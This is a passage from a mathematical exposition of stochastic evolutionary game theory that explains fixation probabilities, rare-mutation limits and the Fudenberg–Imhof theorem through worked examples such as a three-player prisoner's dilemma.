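# Stochastic stability and the dominance of homogeneous states in rare-mutation evolutionary dynamics

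## Populations, imitation and mutation: the model

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game with one another and in which strategies with high payoffs tend to spread. Strategies can spread biologically, when successful individuals leave more offspring, or culturally, when people copy others who are doing better. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price started the field in the 1970s, as Traulsen and Hauert (2008) recount in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. The traditional theory assumes a population so large that random effects average out and the share of each strategy follows a differential equation.

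Real populations are finite, so a worse strategy sometimes spreads by luck and a better one sometimes dies out. Players also occasionally try a strategy that nobody else is using. Stochastic evolutionary dynamics studies how such a population behaves over a very long time. When new strategies appear only rarely, the population spends nearly all of that time in homogeneous states, in which every player uses the same strategy. The time it spends in each state depends on how easily a strategy introduced by a single player can take over a population that uses another.

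### The game and the population

The simplest case is a game between two players with two strategies, A and B. Four numbers describe it.

| | against A | against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A earns | $a$ | $b$ |
| B earns | $c$ | $d$ |

If $a>c$ and $b>d$, A earns more than B whatever the opponent does, so A dominates B. If $a>c$ and $d>b$, each strategy is the best reply to itself, and this is a coordination game. If $c>a$ and $b>d$, each strategy is the best reply to the other, and this is a coexistence game, in which selection maintains a mixture.

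Now take a population of $N$ players in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With two strategies, a single number describes its state, the count $j$ of players who use A. Nobody plays against themselves, so an A-player meets $j-1$ other A-players and $N-j$ B-players, and the average payoffs are

$$\pi_A(j)=\frac{(j-1)a+(N-j)b}{N-1},\qquad \pi_B(j)=\frac{jc+(N-j-1)d}{N-1}.$$

With $K$ strategies, the state is a list of $K$ counts that add up to $N$. The number of possible states grows fast (a hundred players with four strategies have 176,851), but only $K$ of them are homogeneous.

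Most of what follows uses a small example with three players, where A means "cooperate", B means "defect", and $a=3$, $b=1$, $c=4$, $d=2$. This is a prisoner's dilemma because defection dominates, although two cooperators do better than two defectors. Defectors average 2 more than cooperators in both mixed states. A lone cooperator meets two defectors and averages 1, while each defector meets one cooperator and one defector and averages 3. With two cooperators, each cooperator averages 2 and the defector averages 4.

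### Two rules for how strategies spread

Besides payoffs, a model needs a rule for how a player's earnings affect what others do next. Two such rules recur in the literature.

The Moran process comes from population genetics. Each player has a fitness, which in the usual version is $1-\beta+\beta\pi$, a weighted average of a baseline of 1 and the payoff $\pi$ from the game. The parameter $\beta$ is the selection intensity (many papers write $w$). At each time step, one player is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring has its parent's strategy and replaces a player picked at random, so the population stays at size $N$. At $\beta=0$ the game has no effect on who reproduces.

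Pairwise comparison is the more natural rule for learning. Pick a focal player at random, then a role model at random. The focal player compares the two payoffs and copies the role model's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{role model}}-\pi_{\text{focal}})}}.$$

This S-shaped curve is known in physics as the Fermi function, with $\beta$ in place of the inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$, the focal player copies the role model half the time, regardless of payoffs. At $\beta=1$, they copy a role model who earns one unit more 73 per cent of the time, and one who earns one unit less 27 per cent of the time. At $\beta=5$, they copy the one who earns more over 99 per cent of the time. At any finite $\beta$, they still have some chance of copying a role model who earns less.

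The usual Moran fitness has to stay positive, which limits how strong selection can be. Traulsen and Hauert point out that an exponential fitness, $e^{\beta\pi}$, removes this limit. With that choice, the odds that the number of newcomers rises rather than falls by one are the same in the Moran process as under the Fermi rule. A newcomer therefore has the same chance of taking over in both processes, though they differ in speed.

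Neither rule can introduce a strategy that nobody uses, but mutation can. *Strategy abundance in 2×2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) analyses a version in which the focal player copies as above with probability $1-\mu$ and adopts a random strategy with probability $\mu$. The random draw may land on the player's current strategy, so with two strategies only half of all mutations change the player's strategy. Depending on the application, $\mu$ is the probability of a genetic mutation, an experiment or a mistake.

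### A chain with three players

Both rules define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Under pairwise comparison (and under the Moran process), the count $j$ changes by at most one per step. It goes up with probability $T_j^+$ and down with probability $T_j^-$.

Consider the three-player prisoner's dilemma under the Fermi rule, without mutation for now and with $\beta=\tfrac12\ln 2\approx0.35$. A cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 2/3, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 1/3. If there is one cooperator, the count rises when the focal player is a defector (probability 2/3), the role model is the cooperator (1/3) and the focal player copies (1/3), so $T_1^+=2/27$. The count falls when the cooperator is focal (1/3), looks at a defector (2/3) and switches (2/3), so $T_1^-=4/27$. Nothing changes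 with the remaining probability of 21/27. These probabilities are the same with two cooperators.

In the states $j=0$ and $j=3$ there is nobody different to copy, so the chain stays there forever, and these states are called absorbing. The states $j=1$ and $j=2$ are transient, meaning that the chain eventually leaves them for good. From either mixed state, the next step leads to a homogeneous state with probability at least 2/27. The chance that the population is still mixed after $n$ steps is therefore at most $(25/27)^n$, which is less than one in 2,000 for a hundred steps.

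The argument works for any $N$ and any payoffs. From every mixed state, a run of at most $N-1$ steps in one direction makes the population homogeneous, and this run has positive probability. So there is some $\varepsilon>0$ such that, from any mixed state, the population becomes homogeneous within $N-1$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The probability that it is still mixed after $m(N-1)$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. Population geneticists call this event fixation, and *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) describes it as a general feature of such processes in finite populations. Although fixation is certain, it can take impractically long in coexistence games, where $\varepsilon$ can be very small.

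When the mutation rate $\mu$ is positive, no state is absorbing. In an all-defect population, for example, a player now switches to cooperation with probability $\mu/2$ per step. The chain can get from every state to every other, which makes it irreducible, so it has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities $p_0,\dots,p_N$ that one more step leaves unchanged. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, gives this distribution two interpretations: the probability of finding the population in each state after a very long time, wherever it started, and the share of time that a single population spends in each state over the long run.

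For a chain that moves one step at a time the stationary distribution is easy to work out. Over a long run the number of moves from $j$ up to $j+1$ can differ from the number of moves back down by at most one, so the two flows must balance:

$$p_j\,T_j^+=p_{j+1}\,T_{j+1}^-.$$

With $\mu=0.1$, for example, the all-defect population gains a cooperator with probability 0.05 per step, and a lone cooperator disappears with probability 0.15 (0.133 by copying and 0.017 by mutation). The population must then spend a third as much time with one cooperator as with none. Going on up the chain in the same way, and repeating the calculation for smaller mutation rates, gives these shares of time:

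| Mutation rate | No cooperators | One | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 53.6% | 17.9% | 10.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.01 | 76.4% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 19.7% |
| 0.001 | 79.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| limit as $\mu\to0$ | 80% | 0 | 0 | 20% |

As mutation becomes rare, the share of time the population spends in mixed states approaches zero, and the ratio of time spent in the two homogeneous states approaches four to one. The population spends a fifth of its time in the all-cooperator state, even though cooperation is a dominated strategy. This share is large because the population is tiny and selection is fairly weak.

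*When the mean is not enough* (Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla, 2015) describes two stages in how a population with rare mutation reaches its long-run behaviour. The population first moves to a homogeneous state, much as it would without mutation, and which state it reaches depends on where it started. Then, over a much longer time, mutations move it back and forth between homogeneous states often enough that the starting point no longer matters. In the three-player example with very rare mutation, a population that begins with one cooperator soon has about a 6/7 chance of being all-defect and a 1/7 chance of being all-cooperate. These chances shift to 80 and 20 per cent respectively only after many mutations, so the stationary distribution is a poor forecast for a population that has only had time for a few.

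### The chance that one newcomer takes over

The 1/7 in the last paragraph is a fixation probability, and it comes from a short calculation. Let $\phi_j$ be the chance that A takes over when $j$ players use it and no further mutation occurs. Clearly $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_N=1$. In between, one step of the process takes the count down, leaves it alone or takes it up. Averaged over these outcomes, the chance of an eventual takeover must be the same after the step as before it, so what A stands to gain from a step up balances what it stands to lose from a step down:

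$$T_j^+\,(\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j)=T_j^-\,(\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}).$$

Dividing by $T_j^+$ gives a relation between neighbouring differences:

$$\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j=\gamma_j(\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}),\qquad \gamma_j=\frac{T_j^-}{T_j^+}.$$

Each additional A-player improves the odds by $\gamma_j$ times as much as the one before. The first difference is $\phi_1$ itself, since $\phi_0=0$. The second is $\gamma_1\phi_1$, the third $\gamma_1\gamma_2\phi_1$, and so on. All $N$ differences together must add up to $\phi_N-\phi_0=1$. Solving for $\phi_1$, which is the fixation probability $\rho_A$ of a single A-player among B-players, yields

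$$\rho_A=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j}.$$

The probability that A takes over depends only on the ratios $\gamma_j$ of the probability of losing an A player to the probability of gaining one when there are $j$ of them, not on how often the population changes. Under the Fermi rule, $\gamma_j=e^{-\beta(\pi_A(j)-\pi_B(j))}$; in the Moran process, $\gamma_j$ is B's fitness divided by A's. In the three-player example, $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=2$, so a lone cooperator takes over with probability $1/(1+2+4)=1/7$.

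The same differences give the reverse case for free. The last of them, $\phi_N-\phi_{N-1}$, is the chance that $N-1$ A-players fail to eliminate a single B-player, which is $\rho_B$. Hence

$$\frac{\rho_B}{\rho_A}=\prod_{j=1}^{N-1}\gamma_j.$$

For three players the ratio is $2\times2=4$, and a lone defector takes over with probability 4/7. The bottom row of the table shows the same 4:1 ratio. With only two homogeneous states and very rare mutation, the population stays in one state until a newcomer takes over, so it spends more time in the state where newcomers are less likely to succeed. The same formula applies to games with more strategies, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the probability that a single $j$-player takes over a population of $i$-players, calculated from the payoffs of those two strategies.

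Without selection, steps up and down are equally likely, so every $\gamma_j$ equals 1 and the formula gives $\rho_A=1/N$. This also follows from symmetry, because everybody ends up with the strategy of exactly one of the original $N$ players, and each is equally likely to be that player if payoffs make no difference. By the standard criterion, selection favours a newcomer if its chance of taking over is higher than $1/N$, even when that chance is small in absolute terms.

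A closed form exists when A's payoff lead is the same in every mixed state. Call the lead $\delta$, negative if A is behind. This happens when $a-c=b-d$, a condition known as equal gains from switching, and then $\delta=(b-d)-(a-b)/(N-1)$. The second term is there because players do not meet themselves, which in a small population can matter a good deal: in the three-player dilemma it doubles the cooperators' deficit from 1 to 2. All the $\gamma_j$ now equal $e^{-\beta\delta}$, the sum is a geometric series, and

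$$\rho_A=\frac{1-e^{-\beta\delta}}{1-e^{-\beta\delta N}}.$$

This is also the classical result for a mutant with a fixed relative fitness of $e^{\beta\delta}$. When $\beta\delta=0.1$ and there are a hundred players, a newcomer with a strictly better strategy takes over with probability only 0.095, and making the population larger barely changes that. When the strategy fails, it is nearly always because bad luck removes it while it is still rare. When $\beta\delta=-0.1$, the probability drops to about one in 210,000, and it falls exponentially as $N$ grows.

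Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) tested the formula in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* on the same prisoner's dilemma with 20 players. Simulations with 10,000 runs for each starting point matched it. At their weakest selection, $\beta=0.01$, a single cooperator has a 0.36 per cent chance of taking over, against 5 per cent for a neutral newcomer, while a single defector has a 19 per cent chance. (They add up payoffs over all 19 opponents instead of averaging, so their 0.01 corresponds to 0.19 in the notation used here. Values of $\beta$ from different papers often cannot be compared directly.)

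The derivation depends on the count changing by one at a time. The Wright–Fisher process, another standard model, replaces a whole generation at once, and Traulsen and Hauert note that no exact formula for its fixation probabilities is available.

### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

The older way to predict behaviour in a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many games have several. Swapping two numbers in the prisoner's dilemma above, so that $a=4$, $b=1$, $c=3$, $d=2$, turns it into a coordination game. A deviator gets 3 instead of 4 if everyone else plays A, and 1 instead of 2 if everyone else plays B, so both homogeneous states are equilibria. In a large population, an even split is also an equilibrium, because A and B each average 2.5. One can discard the even split because even the smallest disturbance moves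 the population away from it, but the two homogeneous states are both stable against small disturbances. A differential equation for an infinite population does not single out one of them either, since it leads to one or the other depending on where the population starts.

Persistent noise can determine which states a population occupies in the long run. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young (1990) argued that the usual notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a small group of mutants cannot invade, does not account for continual random shocks. A population may return to a state after any single small shock and still spend little time there in the long run, because a series of shocks occasionally pushes it out and returning may be harder than leaving. They defined stability under such shocks and showed how to compute the stable states. In the setting used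 here, a state is stochastically stable if its share of the stationary distribution has a positive limit as the mutation rate goes to zero.

Two papers of 1993 made the idea a standard tool in economics. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which better strategies spread and mutations can occur in every period. In coordination games with two strategies and many players, they found that the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, roughly the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players choose a best reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. Society keeps to one convention for a long time before switching to another, and as mistakes become very rare, it typically spends almost all of its time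 in one particular convention. Young also proved a general theorem on Markov chains with small perturbations that can be used to calculate which convention this is.

In the model of Mailath and colleagues, only the mutations were random. Selection always favoured the higher payoff, so, as Antal and colleagues point out, the population can leave an equilibrium only when enough players mutate at the same time, and the wait for that grows exponentially with population size. Biologists studied the problem with the Moran process, in which selection is random too. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues added game payoffs to that process and asked when a single mutant's chance of taking over exceeds $1/N$. They found that it can do so for a lone reciprocator, who cooperates with those who cooperate, in a population of unconditional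 defectors that is neither very small nor very large. In an infinite population without noise, that reciprocator would die out.

Random selection also changes what we can learn from stochastic stability. One mutant is enough to start a takeover, and under the Fermi rule with finite $N$ and $\beta$ every takeover has some chance of success. Every homogeneous state therefore keeps a positive share in the limit, as both did in the three-player example. Listing the stochastically stable states rules out very little, so we have to compare the sizes of their shares. Selecting a single state requires a second limit, usually letting the population grow, and Sandholm shows that in coexistence games the result depends on which limit is taken first.

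## Why the population is almost always uniform, and how to compute its long-run frequencies

In the three-player prisoner's dilemma with a mutation rate of 0.001, it takes 2,000 steps on average for a cooperator to appear in an all-defect population. Copying then makes the population uniform again in about eight steps on average, removing the cooperator six times out of seven and otherwise making everyone cooperate. Lone defectors appear among cooperators just as rarely, and the population then takes about ten steps to become uniform again. So at a randomly chosen moment, everyone is very probably playing the same strategy.

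Lowering $\mu$ lengthens the waits but not the contests. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (Lessard, 2024) reviews models in which such a separation makes calculation possible, and for rare mutation it takes $1/\mu$ steps as the unit of time. In that unit, the length of the contests goes to zero as $\mu$ does, while the stays in homogeneous states keep their length. The all-defect state lasts 14 units on average, because a cooperator appears every two units and succeeds one time in seven. The all-cooperator state lasts 3.5 units on average, because a defector also appears every two units but succeeds four times in seven. The ratio of these durations is four to one, which the earlier table approached.

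So it may be enough to know how likely a single mutant is to take over a population that uses another strategy. With four strategies, the full chain reduces to four homogeneous states and twelve fixation probabilities, one for each direct move between them. In *Imitation processes with small mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved that this reduction gives the correct long-run frequencies in the limit of rare mutation, under conditions they specify.

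### The theorem and its assumptions

Fix the population size $N$ and let the game have $K$ strategies. The transition probabilities vary continuously with $\mu$, and for every positive $\mu$ the chain can get from any state to any other. Fudenberg and Imhof add five assumptions:

1. Without mutation, a strategy that nobody uses stays absent.
2. Without mutation, every mixed state is transient.
3. From the all-$i$ state, a single $j$-player appears in one step with a probability that, divided by $\mu$, tends to a constant $m_{ij}\ge 0$.
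4. Every other way of leaving the all-$i$ state in one step, such as two mutants at once, has a probability that goes to zero faster than $\mu$.
5. The embedded chain, defined next, has exactly one stationary distribution.

The embedded chain has one state per strategy. It moves from $i$ to $j$ with a probability equal to the relative frequency of the mutation times the chance that the mutant takes over:

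$$\Lambda_{ij}=m_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}\quad(j\neq i),\qquad \Lambda_{ii}=1-\sum_{j\neq i}m_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}.$$

(If a diagonal entry comes out negative, multiply all the $m_{ij}$ by the same small number. This does not affect the result.) The theorem is that, as $\mu\to0$, the share of time in the all-$i$ state tends to $\lambda_i$, where $\lambda$ is the stationary distribution of this small chain. In other words, the $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and satisfy, for every $i$,

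$$\lambda_i\sum_{j\neq i}m_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}\lambda_j\,m_{ji}\,\rho_{ji}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the population leaves the all-$i$ state, and the right side is the rate at which it arrives there.

Most imitation models meet these conditions, including the Moran process and the Fermi rule. The theorem holds even if the count changes by more than one at a time, so it covers the Wright–Fisher process, although one has to approximate or simulate the $\rho_{ij}$ for that process. It also holds if several players can mutate in the same step. If each of $N$ players mutates independently with probability $\mu$, one mutant appears with probability close to $N\mu$ and two with a probability of order $\mu^2$.

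Best-reply models differ because a player who picks the best reply to the current population may reintroduce an absent strategy, as Fudenberg and Imhof point out in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (2008). The stationary distribution can also fail to be unique. In the models of Mailath and colleagues and of Young, one mutant is never enough to displace a convention, so every $\rho_{ij}$ is zero, the embedded chain never moves, and every distribution is stationary. Analyzing those models requires counting how many mutations each transition takes. The stationary distribution is unique whenever a series of single-mutant takeovers can lead from any homogeneous state to any other, and in particular when all the $m_{ij}$ and $\rho_{ij}$ are positive.

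### How much time goes to mixtures

According to Fudenberg and Imhof, the population spends $1-O(\mu)$ of its time in homogeneous states, $O(\mu)$ in states with exactly two strategies, and $o(\mu)$ in states with three or more. $O(\mu)$ means a quantity at most proportional to $\mu$, and $o(\mu)$ means one that shrinks faster than $\mu$ as $\mu$ goes to zero.

The share of time with two strategies present is the rate at which contests begin multiplied by their average length. In the three-player example, contests begin at rate $\mu/2$ in either homogeneous state. They last 7.7 steps on average when a cooperator enters a population of defectors, and 9.6 when a defector enters a population of cooperators. The population spends 80 per cent of its time in the all-defector state and 20 per cent in the all-cooperator state, so the mixed share is about $4.05\mu$, or 0.4 per cent at $\mu=0.001$,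 which agrees with the table in the previous section. Allen and McAvoy (2018), in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*, proved for a wide class of models with two types that the mixed share divided by $\mu$ tends to a finite positive number as $\mu$ goes to zero.

A third strategy can join only if another mutation arrives during a contest or two different mutants appear at once. Contests take up a fraction of the time of order $\mu$, so in most models three strategies are present for a fraction of order $\mu^2$.

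Two models that agree whenever exactly two strategies are present therefore have the same limit distribution $\lambda$, however much they differ when three or more are present. A mixture of three strategies might last a long time once formed, but it has no weight in the limit because, at fixed $N$, its lifetime is finite and its chance of forming goes to zero.

### The proof

As the mutation rate $\mu$ tends to zero, the stationary probability of every mixed state also tends to zero. For each $\mu$, the stationary distribution $p_\mu$ satisfies $p_\mu(s)=\sum_r p_\mu(r)P_\mu(r,s)$, where $P_\mu(r,s)$ is the probability of a step from $r$ to $s$. If the probability of some mixed state did not tend to zero, we could choose a sequence of mutation rates tending to zero along which all the stationary probabilities converge and that state's limit is positive. By continuity, the limiting distribution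 would solve the same equation with $\mu=0$, so it would be a stationary distribution of the mutation-free process. But mixed states are transient in that process, which eventually leaves them for good, so none of its stationary distributions can give them positive probability.

That accounts for the mixed states but doesn't determine how the population divides its time among the homogeneous ones. Without mutation a uniform population never changes, so at $\mu=0$ every probability distribution over the homogeneous states is stationary. To find the one that the long-run frequencies approach as $\mu \to 0$, Fudenberg and Imhof observe the process only while it is in a homogeneous state. This keeps every visit to those states, so the ratios between their shares are the same as in the full process. The omitted time becomes a vanishing fraction of the total as $\mu \to 0$, so the shares themselves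 also have the same limits.

Next come the transition probabilities of the shortened record. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that its next entry after all-$i$ is all-$j$. The direct route is for a $j$-player to appear, with probability close to $m_{ij}\mu$, and then take over. If some other strategy's mutant appears instead, the population can reach all-$j$ before any other homogeneous state only if a $j$-player arrives by a further mutation during the contest, which adds another vanishing factor. Departures with several mutants at once are negligible by assumption. Hence

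$$\frac{q_{ij}}{\mu}\;\longrightarrow\; m_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}\qquad\text{as }\mu\to0.$$

This argument has a gap. The fixation probability $\rho_{ij}$ describes a contest without further mutation, but contests have no maximum length, and however small $\mu$ is, a mutation can occur during a long enough one. The argument therefore needs a bound on the probability of long contests that holds for all small $\mu$ at once. Because every mixed state is transient without mutation, there are $T$ and $\delta>0$ such that the mutation-free population becomes uniform within $T$ steps with probability above $2\delta$, wherever it starts. By continuity, this probability is still above $\delta$ for all sufficiently small $\mu$, so a contest outlasts $nT$ steps with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n$. One can then ignore contests beyond a cut-off length, with a small error bound that does not depend on $\mu$,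 let $\mu$ go to zero, and finally let the cut-off go to infinity.

The shares can be found from the stationary distribution $x$ of the shortened record's transition matrix $Q$, which solves $x(Q-I)=0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\mu$ tends to zero, $Q$ tends to $I$, so every distribution solves the limiting equation. Dividing by $\mu$ before taking the limit leaves the solution unchanged, and $(Q-I)/\mu$ tends to $\Lambda-I$. Since only one distribution $\lambda$ solves $\lambda(\Lambda-I)=0$, the shares converge to $\lambda$.

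### From two strategies to trees

With two strategies and equally common mutations, the balance condition is $\lambda_A\rho_B=\lambda_B\rho_A$, so

$$\lambda_A=\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_A+\rho_B}.$$

In the three-player dilemma, $\rho_A=1/7$ and $\rho_B=4/7$, so cooperation has a long-run frequency of $1/5$. For processes that move one step at a time, we can compute $\lambda_A$ without finding either fixation probability, because $\rho_B/\rho_A$ is the product of all the $\gamma_j$ and $\lambda_A = 1/(1+\prod_j \gamma_j)$.

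With three strategies and equally common mutations, the shares are proportional to sums of products:

$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda_1&\propto \rho_{21}\rho_{31}+\rho_{21}\rho_{32}+\rho_{31}\rho_{23},\\
\lambda_2&\propto \rho_{31}\rho_{12}+\rho_{12}\rho_{32}+\rho_{32}\rho_{13},\\
\lambda_3&\propto \rho_{21}\rho_{13}+\rho_{12}\rho_{23}+\rho_{13}\rho_{23}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each product corresponds to a tree. A tree for state 1 has one arrow out of state 2 and one out of state 3, arranged so that both states eventually lead to 1. There are three such trees: both arrows point straight to 1, or 3 leads to 2 and 2 to 1, or 2 leads to 3 and 3 to 1. Multiplying the takeover probabilities along the arrows of each tree and adding the three products gives the sum for state 1. The formula can be checked by substituting the sums into the balance condition for state 1, $\lambda_1(\rho_{12}+\rho_{13})=\lambda_2\rho_{21}+\lambda_3\rho_{31}$.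 Both sides expand into the same six products.

If mutations are not equally common, replace each $\rho_{ij}$ with $m_{ij}\rho_{ij}$. The rule works for any number of strategies, but the number of trees per state is $K^{K-2}$, which is 16 for four strategies and 125 for five, so in practice people solve the linear equations by computer. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) has the usual recipe: divide each fixation probability by the number of rival strategies, set the diagonal so that every row adds up to 1, and take the eigenvector of the transposed matrix for the eigenvalue 1. The division is harmless, since a factor common to all the moves cancels. (That paper writes the indices of $\rho$ in the opposite order from the one used here, so it is worth checking the convention before copying a formula.)

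### A game with three strategies

Fudenberg and Imhof apply the formula to this game, in which rows give a player's own strategy and columns the opponent's:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy 1 earns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 earns | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Each strategy is the only best reply to itself, so all three homogeneous states are Nash equilibria, and equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect one over another. Payoffs are highest when everyone plays strategy 3 and lowest when everyone plays strategy 1. Strategies spread by the Moran process, with fitness equal to payoff ($\beta=1$), and all mutations are equally common.

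Take ten players and suppose one of them switches from 1 to 2. The 1-players earn 1 whoever they meet. The lone 2-player meets only 1-players and earns 0.1, so its numbers are ten times as likely to fall as to rise at the next change. A second 2-player would bring the payoff up to 0.37, and with five of them it passes 1. Most newcomers never get that far. The formula from the previous section gives $\rho_{12}=1/228$, and the same calculation for the other pairs completes the table:

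| Population | 1 takes over | 2 takes over | 3 takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All play 1 | – | 0.0044 | 0.0052 |
| All play 2 | 0.0168 | – | 0.0463 |
| All play 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0033 | – |

A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would take over one time in ten. All six invasions succeed less often than that, so selection opposes them. The three tree sums are 0.00171, 0.00015 and 0.00053. Scaled to add up to 1, they give the limit distribution that Fudenberg and Imhof report, $\lambda=(0.716,\,0.061,\,0.223)$. The population spends most of its time in the state with the lowest payoff, because that state is the hardest to leave.

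The ratio of $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_3$ is 3.2, but $\rho_{31}/\rho_{13}$ is 5.0. With three or more strategies, the relative shares of two states cannot in general be computed from the transitions between them alone. Here the population sometimes moves from 1 to 3 through 2. Strategy 3 replaces 2 much more easily than 1 does, so on balance the population circulates from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

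With fifty players the result reverses, and $\lambda=(0.082,\,0.000,\,0.918)$. The payoffs are the same, but players do not meet themselves, so a 3-player misses an opponent worth 4 while a 1-player misses one worth only 1. Among ten players this handicap is large enough to determine the result. If self-encounters counted, $\rho_{13}$ would be about 4.5 times $\rho_{31}$ instead of a fifth of it. Among fifty players the handicap is small, and a single 3-player is about eleven times as likely to take over a population of 1-players as a single 1-player is to take over a population of 3-players.

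### When some mutations are rarer than others

Fudenberg and Imhof then change the example so that users of strategy 2 mutate a hundred times less often, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes. Payoffs and fixation probabilities stay the same.

| Players | Mutation out of strategy 2 | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | $\lambda_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | as common as the rest | 0.716 | 0.061 | 0.223 |
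| 10 | a hundred times rarer | 0.101 | 0.867 | 0.032 |
| 50 | as common as the rest | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.918 |
| 50 | a hundred times rarer | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.914 |

With ten players, strategy 2 goes from least common to most common. The population still moves through the homogeneous states in the same random order, but each stay in the all-2 state lasts a hundred times longer, so the odds of finding it there rise a hundredfold, from about 0.065 to 6.5. The tree formula gives the same result because every tree for state 1 or state 3 contains exactly one arrow out of state 2, and the trees for state 2 contain none. With fifty players the odds also rise a hundredfold, but only from about 0.00004 to 0.004.

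The result of Mailath and colleagues is not sensitive in this way because, as $\mu$ goes to zero, the number of mutations needed to leave an equilibrium outweighs any fixed ratio between mutation rates. When a single mutation is enough to leave any homogeneous state, the probabilities of moving between these states are all of the same order in $\mu$, so their constants affect the long-run frequencies. Giving all mutations the same probability is therefore a substantive assumption, even when it looks neutral.

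The mutation process also sets the baseline for judging the effect of selection. *Stationary frequencies and mixing times for neutral drift processes with spatial structure* (McAvoy, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) proves that if no trait has an advantage, the long-run frequencies of traits are those of the mutation process alone, whatever the population's size, structure or update rule. In the limit of rare mutation, these frequencies become the shares of time the population spends in each homogeneous state, as *The coalescent in finite populations with arbitrary, fixed structure* (Allen and McAvoy, 2024) derives from Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem. With three strategies and equally common mutations, the baseline is one third each. If strategy 2 mutates a hundred times less often than the others, its baseline is 98 per cent. Selection therefore lowers its frequency to the 86.7 per cent in the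 table, though a comparison with one third would wrongly suggest that selection favours it.

The range of possible mutations can matter as much as their frequency. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) cites a comparison of two mutation schemes for strategies that respond to the previous round of a repeated game. Mutations that could change only one element of the current strategy led to less cooperation than mutations that could produce any of the strategies.

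### Populations with structure

So far the state has been a list of counts, which is enough only if it does not matter who uses which strategy. If players have fixed neighbours, how easily a mutant spreads may depend on where it appears. Fudenberg and Imhof's general theorem allows any finite set of states, and its end points are all the states that are absorbing without mutation. The probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is then a sum over the states that a single mutation can produce from $i$. Each term is the probability of that state times the probability that the process goes on from there to $j$.

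They illustrate it with a model by the economist Glenn Ellison in which an odd number of players stand in a circle and play a coordination game with their two nearest neighbours, always choosing a best reply. A single player who adopts the risk-dominant strategy is enough to start its spread round the whole circle, while a single player who abandons it soon switches back. So the embedded chain can enter the risk-dominant state but cannot leave, and $\lambda$ gives that state all the weight. The uniqueness assumption allows at most one such state.

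McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives another proof and weakens a condition. For positive $\mu$ the process must still have a unique stationary distribution, but it no longer has to be able to reach every state from every other. This covers, for example, a model in which mutation never reintroduces a certain strategy after it dies out. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the method to separate populations that play against each other.

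For two types, A and B, Allen and McAvoy's 2018 paper covers any fixed spatial arrangement and any fixed genetic system, including species with two sexes and insects with sterile workers. Its main requirement is that at least one position in the population can pass its type on to all the others. Mutations occur at births, so the number of births matters as well. Let $\nu$ be the chance that a mutation produces A rather than B, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the expected number of births per step when everyone is A or everyone is B. Then

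$$\lambda_A=\frac{\nu\, b_B\,\rho_A}{\nu\, b_B\,\rho_A+(1-\nu)\,b_A\,\rho_B}.$$

If an all-A population replaces its members twice as fast as an all-B population, B-mutants have twice as many chances to arise per step, which halves the odds of finding the population in the all-A state. Each fixation probability is now an average over the places where a mutant can first appear, weighted towards places that turn over quickly. Lessard has a similar result for a population divided into local groups, which depends on the probability that a mutant starting in a randomly chosen group takes over.

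Allen and McAvoy also looked at the brief periods when both types are present. Mutation bias changes $\lambda$, but in the limit it does not change how the mixed time divides among the mixed states. With two types, takeovers must alternate, so in the long run A and B take over equally often. A and B mutants must therefore arise in the ratio $\rho_B$ to $\rho_A$, whatever the bias. In the three-player dilemma, lone cooperators appear four times as often as lone defectors.

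### How rare, how long and which strategy

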